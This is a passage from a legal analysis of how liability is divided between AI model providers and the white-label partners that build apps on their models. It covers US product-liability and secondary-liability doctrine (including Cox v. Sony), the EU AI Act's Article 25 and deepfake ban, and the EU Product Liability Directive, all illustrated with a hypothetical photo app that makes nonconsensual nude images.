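If a court treats the model as a product, liability under the first branch of section 5 depends on whether the model itself is defective. American law recognises three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of thousands. Such defects would be rare in a hosted model because partners generally share the same model, though a botched update might qualify.

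A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a danger. A provider would be vulnerable to a warning-defect claim if it knew its model often got children's drug doses wrong and sold it to the developer of a clinic app without saying so. The sophisticated-buyer defence would be weak here, because the developer may have no way to discover the problem before it affects a patient.

The third kind, a design defect, is the most likely claim. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family in *Raine*, a suit over ChatGPT, relies on that test. The test is awkward for a white-label model because the consumer may not know that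 the model exists. A court would probably have to ask what people expect of the finished app, which would make the partner's choices relevant again.

A single harmful output does not prove a design defect, because any model that handles millions of requests will sometimes produce one, and the same request can get a different reply the next time. Repeated testing would give a plaintiff stronger evidence. Suppose an image model undresses the person in an uploaded photograph in 40 attempts out of 100, and an available filter reduces that to two while blocking a few harmless edits. Those results would be good evidence of a reasonable alternative design. If the filter instead blocked a third of all swimwear and medical pictures, the provider could argue that the filter would ruin the product for lawful users.

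The provider may also object that a missing filter is not a flaw in the model, since the partner can add its own. Some older cases support this. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a metalworking company built an industrial tank to the buyer's specifications, with holes cut for safety devices. The buyer never installed the devices, and New Jersey's highest court held that the company had no duty to install them or to warn about their absence.

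But the reasoning in those cases depends on what the supplier would need to know. The metalworking company would have had to study the buyer's whole system, just as a model provider would have to study a partner's app before deciding whether it needs an age check or a warning about drug interactions. A provider needs no such study to see that an image model should refuse to make sexual pictures of children. Every partner needs that safeguard, and the provider can build it once for all of them. The main reason for sparing makers of general-purpose parts therefore doesn't apply, and a court could reasonably treat the lack of that safeguard as a defect in the model itself.

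Sexual images of adults are harder because some are lawful, and a model cannot tell from a photograph whether the person consented. A provider could still block nude edits of uploaded photographs without blocking nudity in general. This would stop some people from editing pictures of themselves, which seems a small loss compared with the harm to people like the woman in the photo-app example. Conversations about suicide are harder still, because a novelist's writing tool and a companion app for lonely teenagers need different responses, and the provider may not know which it is supplying.

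### When help becomes substantial participation

A model that is not defective in itself can still expose its provider to liability under the second branch of section 5. The official comment gives examples of substantial participation. The buyer may invite the supplier to design a part specifically for the finished product, or to help change the product so that the part will fit. The supplier may also play a large role in choosing which part to use. However, a supplier that simply builds to the buyer's specification has not substantially participated. Applied to the photo app, the comment suggests roughly these answers:

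| What the provider does | Is it substantial participation? |
|---|---|
| Publishes documentation and sample code for all customers | No |
| Answers the partner's technical questions | Not by itself |
| Lets the partner fine-tune a model with self-service tools | Probably not |
| Tunes a model to the partner's written specification | Probably not, if the partner alone decides how the app will use it |
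| Chooses the model, writes the system prompt and sets the filters with the partner | Probably |
| Redesigns the app's editing features around the model | Yes, if the new features are what make the app dangerous |

Custom tuning is the hardest of these to classify. *Garcia* mentions an earlier Florida case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. The court held that this was not enough, because most parts are designed to work in some finished product. But a seat is a small part of a car, and Saturn designed the rest. In a companion app, the character's personality may be most of what the customer is paying for. If the provider's engineers tune a model to be more affectionate and to keep users talking longer, they are designing the product, even if the contract describes their work as technical support.

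The rule may also discourage useful help. A provider that sends an engineer to improve a partner's self-harm filter becomes more involved in the app's design than one that ignores the partner. Section 5 reduces this problem by imposing liability only if the integration makes the product defective. Work that only made the app safer should not make the provider liable under that section, but the provider may have to prove in court what its engineer did.

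### When the partner removes a safeguard

Even if the model is defective, the provider is liable only if the defect caused the harm. If a partner switched off a filter, the provider can argue that the photo app would have refused the request had the partner left it on. In Davis's case, the trial court accepted a similar argument about the light curtain and found that the presses were not the legal cause of the injury.

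Komatsu's presses were in someone else's factory when the buyer ran them without a working light curtain. By contrast, a provider that hosts its model decides whether partners may switch a filter off, and its own systems process each request after they do. If the provider lets any customer switch the filter off without asking why, switching it off is a foreseeable use of a feature the provider designed. The partner may still deserve most of the blame, but American courts can often divide responsibility between defendants.

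The provider's position is better if the partner defeats a safeguard that the provider tried to keep in place, for example by disguising requests so that the filter does not recognise them. Fine-tuning is less clear-cut because, as Williams and colleagues warned, a partner's training can weaken a model's refusals even when the partner means no harm. A provider that knows this, sells fine-tuning as a feature and never tests the result will have difficulty claiming that the loss of safeguards was a surprise.

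With open weights, the dispute is the one Stability AI may face, over whether the app's maker would have removed any safeguard anyway.

A court can test some of these claims by experiment. An expert could send the harmful request to the same version of the model many times, first with the partner's system prompt and settings and then with the provider's defaults. If the model refuses under the defaults but complies under the partner's settings, the partner's changes probably caused it to comply. If it complies about equally often under both, the provider has little basis for blaming the partner. The test works only if the provider still has that version of the model and someone kept the partner's settings from the day of the harm.

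## Does putting another name on the product move the responsibility?

The photo app carries the partner's name, not the provider's. American courts faced the same situation long before software, when shops and wholesalers sold other companies' goods under their own labels. Under Section 400 of the 1965 Restatement (Second) of Torts, anyone who "puts out as his own product a chattel [movable object] manufactured by another" is as liable as if they had made it. Lawyers call such a seller an apparent manufacturer.

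According to the official comment, the rule exists because buyers rely on the name, assuming that the company on the label either made the product carefully or chose a careful maker. Printing "made for" in front of the seller's name usually isn't enough to avoid liability, because people read the large name and miss the small print. The seller avoids liability if the label makes clear who made the goods and that the seller only distributes them.

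The Washington Supreme Court applied the rule in 2018 in *Rublee v. Carrier Corp.* Bruce Rublee, a machinist at a naval shipyard, died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The shipyard had used asbestos cement made by Quigley, a subsidiary of the drug company Pfizer, and Pfizer's logo appeared on the packaging. The court held that a jury should decide whether ordinary consumers would have thought Pfizer was the manufacturer, regardless of what the shipyard's professional buyers knew.

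The rule let the family sue another company as well, but it didn't protect Quigley. Section 400 doesn't release the actual manufacturer, so a model provider can't escape an American claim just because the product carries its partner's name.

The rule matters most when a partner changes little more than the name and colours of somebody else's chatbot. It matters less for the photo app, because the partner built the app and so is already its actual manufacturer. The rule also covers only products, so the dispute about whether a model is a product would come up again.

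### When a new name moves duties under the EU AI Act

The name on a product matters more under the EU AI Act, which regulators enforce mainly through fines. The Act's own definition of "provider", reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, covers anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark.

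The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which also includes components such as a user interface. The photo-app company is therefore the "provider" of the app from the start, and the company behind the model is the "provider" of the model. Each company has its own duties, which don't replace the other's.

Article 25 deals with a different situation, in which one company has already put a complete AI system on the market and another company takes it over. It concerns high-risk systems, which include software for ranking job applicants or assessing borrowers, and safety components in some regulated products. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the current text, under which a partner becomes the "provider" in any of these cases:

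- **Rebranding.** The partner puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. For example, a recruitment agency sells another company's CV-ranking software under its own logo.
- **Substantial modification.** The partner makes a substantial change to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. The agency might retrain the CV ranker to score video interviews.
- **Change of purpose.** The partner gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A lender might turn a general chatbot into a tool for deciding who gets a loan.

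The partner then takes on all the duties of a high-risk "provider", such as managing risks, keeping technical documentation and having the system assessed before sale. The company that first marketed the system stops being the provider of that specific system. A new logo can therefore move responsibility here, which is why *Thinking of affixing your logo to an AI system*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns companies about the regulatory burden they may take on.

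Unlike the other cases, the rebranding case applies "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the obligations differently. The agency could therefore pay the original maker to keep doing the compliance work. It is less clear whether a regulator would have to accept that contract as a defense if nobody did the work.

### What the original maker still owes

The original maker must still cooperate closely with the new "provider" and supply the information and technical access it needs to comply. The European Union's "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original maker must now hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. For example, if the maker of the CV ranker knows that the tool marks down people with career gaps, the maker has to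 tell the agency.

However, the original maker can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exclusion originally referred only to the duty to hand over documentation, but the omnibus added the duty to cooperate. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and a partner that ignored it would become the "provider" of a high-risk system without any right to the information it needed.

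The exclusion begins "This paragraph shall not apply", but the same paragraph contains the rule that releases the original maker. Under a literal reading, a company that forbids high-risk use would remain the "provider" of the partner's altered system, while a company that allows it would not. The drafters probably meant to remove only the cooperation and documentation duties, since the rest of the sentence mentions no others.

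Another part of Article 25 requires the "provider" of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the "provider" needs. The omnibus added "AI model" to the list of supplies covered, so the requirement now clearly applies to a company that supplies only a model. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. It's hard to see how the developer of an open-weight model could sign an agreement with every business that downloads it, although the model's licence might serve as the agreement.

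None of this applies yet. The omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Duties that stay with the model's developer

When a partner builds an app on a general-purpose model, the model's developer keeps the duties attached to the model itself. Article 53 of the Act requires the developer to document how it trained and tested the model, explain its capabilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group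 if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Fine-tuning can make the partner the "provider" of a new model. European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 set the threshold for fine-tuning at a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the partner can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models in the most capable group and a third of 10²³ for others. A partner that crosses the threshold has a model provider's duties only for what it changed.

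A partner could modify a model enough to become a provider itself, as Cursor may have done with Composer 2. According to figures from a Cursor executive, Cursor's own training used roughly three times as much computing as Moonshot's base model, which is nine times the Commission's threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is probably the "provider" of a new model.

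Few partners will do that much training, and the photo-app company certainly won't. The threshold is easy to apply but is a poor measure of risk, because a partner may need very little computing power to weaken a model's refusals. The original developer then remains the only "provider" of the model, even if it knows nothing about the change, though the partner is still responsible for the app.

Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market but a partner builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the Commission treats the partner as the model's "provider".

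White-labelling also divides supervision. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. According to the recitals to the EU's omnibus, it should also have exclusive charge of apps built on those models when the same corporate group makes both, with some exceptions. National authorities generally supervise an unrelated partner's app. If the photo app were investigated, one regulator could therefore examine the app's filters while another examined the model's training.

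### The EU ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes

Editing photographs is not a high-risk use, so Article 25 does little for the woman in the photo-app example. The omnibus added more relevant bans to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. They cover AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

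A company breaks the ban if it markets a system for making such images. The photo-app company would deny doing that, since most of its customers want a new background. But a system with a lawful purpose is also illegal if it meets both parts of another test:

1. Its design, training or features make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
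2. It lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

An app that undresses the person in a photograph in 40 of 100 attempts would surely meet the first part. A working filter and a prompt response to complaints might protect it under the second.

It is less clear whether the company behind the model can break the ban. Article 5 covers AI systems, and a bare model is not one. However, a provider that hosts the model with its own filters and abuse monitoring supplies something closer to a complete system. The recitals also list possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, which mainly the model's developer controls. A regulator could cite that list to argue that the drafters had model developers in mind.

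The test is narrower for those who only use a system, whom the Act calls "deployers". They break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the forbidden images. People who use AI for private purposes don't count as deployers, so someone who uses it at home to turn a colleague's photograph into a fake nude would normally face other laws, including criminal law.

A company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The woman receives none of that money. Under the recitals, she can still use national laws on privacy, image rights and dignity, and for some injuries she can also use the EU's product liability rules.

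### EU product liability reaches both companies

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim seeking compensation has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. Unlike Article 25 of the AI Act, the directive has no rule releasing the original maker when somebody else puts their name on the product.

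The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date was originally 9 December, which meant that neither directive covered products launched that day, because the old one applies only to earlier products. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

The European Union's directive counts software as a product, and its recitals include software that customers use through the cloud, so a hosted model can qualify. The recitals exclude pure information, such as the content of an e-book. A provider might argue that a harmful picture or answer is only content, but a victim could reply that her complaint is about software that produces such content on request.

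The photo-app company is liable as a manufacturer because it developed the app. It would also be liable if it had put its name on someone else's app and presented itself as the maker. The old directive had a similar rule, which the EU's Court of Justice applied in 2022 in *Fennia v Philips*. A coffee machine that carried Philips's trademark, but was made in Romania by a Philips subsidiary, had caused a fire in a Finnish home. The court held that the trademark was enough to make Philips liable as a producer, alongside the subsidiary.

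The model provider is liable as a component manufacturer. The directive's definition of a component includes intangible items and digital services that a product needs in order to work, so it covers a hosted model. The victim has to show that the model was defective, that it made the app defective, and that the app company integrated the model or agreed to its integration. A partner that calls the provider's API has clearly integrated the model.

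The provider has a defence that resembles the American component-parts rule. It isn't liable if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or from the app company's instructions. A system prompt that told the model to ignore its usual limits on nudity would be good evidence.

A manufacturer can also normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defence isn't available when software under the manufacturer's control causes the defect, and control includes the ability to supply updates. A provider that hosts its model can update it at any time, so it will struggle to use this defence if an update makes the model dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model has a better argument because it can publish a new version but can't make anyone install it. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that a developer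 supplies outside any commercial activity.

### Who pays, and for what

If both companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. Suppose a court awards the woman €50,000 and the app company has no money. The provider must pay all €50,000. It can then seek a contribution from the app company under national law, but it may recover nothing. If each company owed only its own share, the woman would be unable to recover the app company's share.

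The provider can't reduce an injured person's compensation by showing that a third party, such as the user who typed the prompt, contributed to the harm. A contract clause that makes the partner responsible for everything has no effect on the injured person's claim either, because member states must make sure that no contract term limits or excludes liability towards injured people.

Contracts matter more between the companies. The directive lets a software maker agree with a customer that the customer won't seek repayment from it, provided the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. This could help a start-up that supplies a specialised model to a carmaker. The provision doesn't apply to the photo-app example, where the provider is large and the partner is tiny.

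The directive's main weakness for the woman is that it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data. Psychological harm counts as personal injury only if it is medically recognised, so humiliation alone would not be enough. If a doctor diagnoses her with post-traumatic stress disorder, she can claim for treatment and lost earnings, and for her suffering if national law allows. The recitals exclude claims based only on a breach of privacy.

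Several rules help people who don't know who is behind a brand. Once a victim makes a plausible case, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. The woman could sue the app company first and get the invoices that name the model provider. The three-year limit for suing the provider doesn't start until she knows, or should know, who it is, but there is also a general limit of ten years from the product's launch.

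If she shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage she suffered, a judge must also presume that the product was defective. She could argue that the new deepfake ban is such a requirement. If a court agreed, a regulator's finding against the app under the AI Act would make her claim much easier to prove, though the company could still rebut the presumption.

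These rights depend on national legislation, because a directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line. If the woman's country missed the deadline, she would have to rely on the older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. She might also be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay.

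### How American statutes and bills divide the burden

The United States has no comparable federal law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow. Companies can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. In a white-label dispute, neither the model provider nor its partner can escape liability by blaming the model's autonomy, but each can still argue that the other was at fault.

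Colorado goes further in dividing responsibility, though only for automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaced the state's broader AI law from 2024. A "developer" must tell "deployers", the businesses that use its system, about intended uses, known limitations and known harmful uses. If a decision breaks the state's discrimination laws, a court decides how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer.

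Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and a court finds the employer 70 per cent at fault and the developer 30 per cent. The developer would owe $30,000. If the employer went bankrupt, the applicant might never receive the other $70,000, because the law doesn't create joint liability beyond what existing law allows. The law also voids some indemnities, which are promises by one company to cover another's liability.

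Under this part of Colorado's law, a developer is liable for discrimination only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to. A model provider may fall outside the law entirely. A company is not a developer if its component ends up in a decision system without its "actual knowledge". The law also excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. As with the AI Act's exclusion for high-risk use, a written restriction can remove a provider's duties, but in Colorado the chatbot's marketing and configuration also matter.

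The Colorado law makes some white-label suppliers easier to identify. After an unfavourable decision, a consumer can ask for the name of the system and its developer, as far as the deployer has that information. The consumer may learn only which company sold the finished tool, since the law doesn't expressly require a list of everyone who contributed a model. Consumers can't sue for breaches of the law's new duties, which only the state attorney general can enforce.

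Governor Jared Polis signed the law on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Draft rules from October keep that date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least another year on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. The attorney general has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

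The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal product liability law for AI. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, senators introduced it in September 2025, and it was still in committee in mid-2026. Developers would be liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, among other things. Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

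The bill would also let a victim recover from a deployer when the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer. This would help someone harmed by a local company's app that runs on a model from a foreign developer the court can't reach. The woman has the opposite problem, because the partner is abroad and the provider is nearby. She would need to show that the provider's own model was defective. The bill would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability under it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary.

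The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would move responsibility away from developers by giving them immunity from certain civil claims when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI to serve clients. To qualify, developers would have to publish specified information about how their models work and where they fail. The reasoning is that a trained professional can check the output. This argument is fairly persuasive for a doctor who reads an AI summary of a visit she attended, but less so if the summary leaves out something she had no reason to look for. The bill would not protect the provider in the photo-app example, since the app's users are not professionals serving clients.

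Assuming that the relevant country's or state's law applies, the rules lead to these results for the photo app:

| Rule | The partner, which sells the app | The provider, which hosts the image model |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent-manufacturer rule (US) | Liable as a manufacturer, which it already is | Not released by the partner's logo |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | No transfer of duties, because photo editing is not high-risk; the partner is the app's "provider" anyway | Keeps its own duties |
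| EU AI Act, model duties | None, unless it does an enormous amount of further training | Must document the model and inform the partner |
| EU AI Act, deepfake ban | Faces fines if the app foreseeably makes such images and lacks adequate safeguards | Faces the same test if its hosted service counts as an AI system |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liable if the app is defective and the woman has a medically recognised injury | Liable for the full amount if a defect in the model made the app defective |
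| California AB 316 | Can't blame the AI; can blame the provider or the user | Can't blame the AI; can blame the partner or the user |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Not covered, because editing a photo is not a decision about a job, loan or similar matter | Not covered, for the same reason |
| AI LEAD Act, if enacted | Liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it | Open to a direct claim over defective design or inadequate warnings |
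| RISE Act, if enacted | No immunity | No immunity |

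## What must a supplier know before it answers for a customer's wrong?

Unlike product liability, secondary liability usually depends on what a company knew about the wrongdoer, and American courts use different tests for different kinds of claim.

Suppose ten people write to the image model's provider over three months. Each complaint names the photo app and describes a sexual image that somebody made with it from an ordinary picture. The app's website has a page promising to undress anyone in a photograph. The provider doesn't reply, and the app can still use the model. These facts would establish most of the woman's case under some legal tests but would hardly help her under others.

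### Intent to promote the wrong

The hardest test to meet comes from copyright law. It could apply to the photo app because the woman normally owns the copyright in the original picture if she took it herself.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. Although Sony could easily have guessed that they would, the Supreme Court held that selling the recorder to the public was not contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging someone else to infringe copyright. The court reached this result because people could use the recorder lawfully, for example to tape a programme and watch it later.

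*Grokster* (2005) concerned two companies that distributed file-sharing software. The software had lawful uses, but the companies had marketed it to people who used earlier piracy services. They also declined to filter out infringing files, and they earned more as use grew. The Supreme Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducing infringement. The lack of filters supported that conclusion but would not have been enough alone.

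An image model that changes backgrounds and haircuts has many lawful uses, so its provider gets the same protection Sony got unless the provider encouraged unlawful ones.

### Cox v. Sony

For decades, lower courts also held companies liable if they knew about specific infringement and materially contributed to it. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox is an internet provider that had about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies had hired MarkMonitor to detect illegal file-sharing. In roughly two years, the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe.

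Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice, and after more notices it suspended access until the subscriber responded. If notices kept coming, the subscriber had to phone Cox to restore the connection. After 13 notices, Cox could end the service for good. It did this to only 32 subscribers during the period, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited messages in which Cox employees put subscription revenue ahead of acting on notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement identified.

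A jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, nearly $100,000 per work. An appeal court rejected vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, and ordered the damages to be reassessed. But it upheld contributory liability, reasoning that supplying a service to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough.

The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

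- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, such as advertising.
- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had done neither. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it was not enough, so the 32 terminations didn't matter.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too narrow. Her main objection concerned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Congress meant the protection to reward providers that act on notices of infringement. If knowing about infringement never makes a provider liable, the provider gains nothing from the protection. Sotomayor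 gave the example of a customer who tells a shop that another provider cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him a connection without risking liability. Cox's lawyer conceded that the 1998 protection would no longer have any effect.

The majority answered that the 1998 law creates defences and no duties, and that under its terms, failing to qualify does not count against a company's other defences. This is a fair reading of the text, but it doesn't explain why Congress would offer protection from a liability that didn't exist. Congress can't have meant to protect companies that induce infringement, since they are unlikely to have a reasonable policy against it.

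There is already a small sign that Sotomayor was right about the incentive. Publishers had sued Google over advertisements for counterfeit textbooks, and after the ruling Google dropped its defence under the 1998 law. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reports that the judge then saw no need for the publishers to get the infringement notices they had requested. This makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether Google handles notices less carefully, though it doesn't prove that it does.

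Lyons (2026), in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, defends the *Cox* ruling because it concentrates liability on the people most responsible for the harm. That argument suits Cox, which carried its customers' traffic and could not tell who in a household had downloaded a song. It is less persuasive for a company whose own model produces the infringing picture. The copyright owner may also have a direct claim against that company, which *Cox* doesn't restrict.

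### What Cox has meant for AI companies

The ruling quickly changed the copyright lawsuits against OpenAI in New York. In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein had let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue a contributory claim over infringement by ChatGPT's users. *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim based on OpenAI's alleged circumvention* (2025), a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows these lawsuits, says the standard he applied required only "actual or constructive knowledge."

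Eight months later, Ziff Davis, the New York Times and the Daily News had all given up their claims that OpenAI materially contributed to its users' infringement (*Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026). The two newspapers also wanted to bring new theories against Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Judge Stein refused because they could have raised those theories before *Cox*, so he didn't decide whether the theories would have succeeded.

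A group of book authors is still pressing a related claim that Microsoft built a custom supercomputer for OpenAI while knowing, or having reason to know, that OpenAI was copying their books. In a brief filed in September, Microsoft (2026) argues that tailoring a system to a customer is not the same as tailoring it to infringement, since OpenAI could have used the same machine to train models on licensed or out-of-copyright books. This is one side's argument, but it closely follows the wording of *Cox*. If the court accepts it, custom engineering for a single known partner would not by itself create contributory copyright liability, although similar work might still count as substantial participation under the component-parts rule.

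Copyright owners have done better when they could point to one specific tool. Authors suing NVIDIA allege that its software for building language models included scripts that downloaded and prepared a dataset containing pirated books. NVIDIA argued that the software as a whole had many lawful uses. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) explains that in May 2026 a California judge considered the scripts separately. Because the authors had alleged that the scripts had no purpose except to speed up infringement, the judge let them proceed on the theory that NVIDIA provided a service tailored to infringement. The judge also let them proceed on inducement, even though they did not allege that NVIDIA had advertised the scripts for piracy.

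Dividing up a product this way could matter a great deal to model providers. An image model has many lawful uses, but a ready-made "remove clothing" setting may have very few. If a court examines the setting separately, the provider can't defend it by citing the model's other uses, such as changing a photo's background.

A supplier's marketing can also keep a case from being dismissed early. Disney and other studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, the studios said MiniMax had used clips of their characters in its promotional material and had sponsored tutorials on making such videos. On 22 May 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the direct and secondary claims, finding that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts" (quoted in MLex, *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by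 movie studios*, 2026).

The ruling closest to the ten unanswered complaints came in a photography company's suit against Twitter. The company alleged that it had sent Twitter more than 100 notices about specific pictures and that Twitter had done nothing. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a California judge let the company's copyright claims continue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because the defendant in that case had at least tried to discourage infringement.

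The distinction fits poorly with what the Supreme Court said, though it is appealing. The majority mentioned Cox's warnings as evidence that Cox had not induced infringement, but it did not say that a company without a warning system would be liable for staying silent. A provider that ignores complaints might lose under the Twitter ruling, but it would have a good argument on appeal.

### Why Cox doesn't settle other claims

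Thomas's reasoning depends on the history of copyright law. The Copyright Act doesn't mention secondary liability, so the justices were reluctant to extend it beyond what their earlier decisions had recognised. They also borrowed from patent law, which has similar rules on inducement and on products made specifically for infringement.

Claims for invasion of privacy, negligence or emotional distress come mainly from state law. State courts have their own rules on when one person is liable for another's wrong, and *Cox*, a Supreme Court decision about a federal copyright statute, doesn't replace them. Lawyers for AI companies will still cite *Cox* in these cases, and some judges may find its reasoning persuasive. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) suggests a narrower effect, that the decision may rule out aiding-and-abetting liability within copyright.

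Other statutes have their own tests. Law360's *Cox, Hikma Rulings Set Stage For Trademark Liability Fights* points out that trademark law keeps an older and possibly broader rule for intermediaries. Consumer-protection laws vary too. California's unfair competition law, which the Tennessee teenagers invoked against xAI, doesn't require intent, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The woman in the photo-app example paid the app company nothing, so that law may not help her.

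A statute can also exclude secondary liability altogether. In June 2026, Falun Gong members lost a Supreme Court case against Cisco. They accused the company of working closely with China to build a surveillance system that officials used to find and torture believers. Cisco denied wrongdoing and said it did not customise products for repression. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, the Court held that neither of the two human-rights statutes the plaintiffs relied on allows private lawsuits for aiding and abetting, so stronger proof of what Cisco knew would not have saved those claims.

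### Specific knowledge and substantial help

Section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts is a common starting point for aiding and abetting in American tort law. It makes a person liable for someone else's wrong if they know that the other person is breaching a duty and substantially help or encourage the breach. Unlike *Cox*, it doesn't require advertising or a service made for wrongdoing. However, the Supreme Court has read similar rules in federal law to require more than knowing about the wrong while carrying on ordinary business.

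In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, arguing that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money but removed too little of its content. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the platforms had offered ISIS the same service they offered everyone else, and their connection to the attack was remote. The Court said that knowledge and help should be weighed together, so a defendant that gave only slight help must have had a more culpable state of mind to be liable.

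The U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to a supply chain in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico accused seven American gunmakers of aiding dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers. It said the companies knew who the rogue dealers were and kept supplying them, failed to supervise dealers, and designed guns that appealed to drug cartels.

A federal statute protects gunmakers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, so Mexico had to show that the gunmakers had knowingly broken the law by aiding and abetting dealers who broke it. Its claim failed partly because the gunmakers sold to wholesale distributors, who then sold to the dealers. Mexico also didn't name the rogue dealers, give good grounds for thinking that the gunmakers could identify them, or say that those dealers got better terms. The Court accepted that the gunmakers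 knew some dealers were breaking the law, but considered this indifference rather than aiding and abetting.

It also doubted whether selling to a known rogue dealer would by itself count as aiding and abetting. That weakens the woman's case, because even if she proves that the provider knew exactly what the photo app was doing, the provider can argue that leaving an account open is ordinary business.

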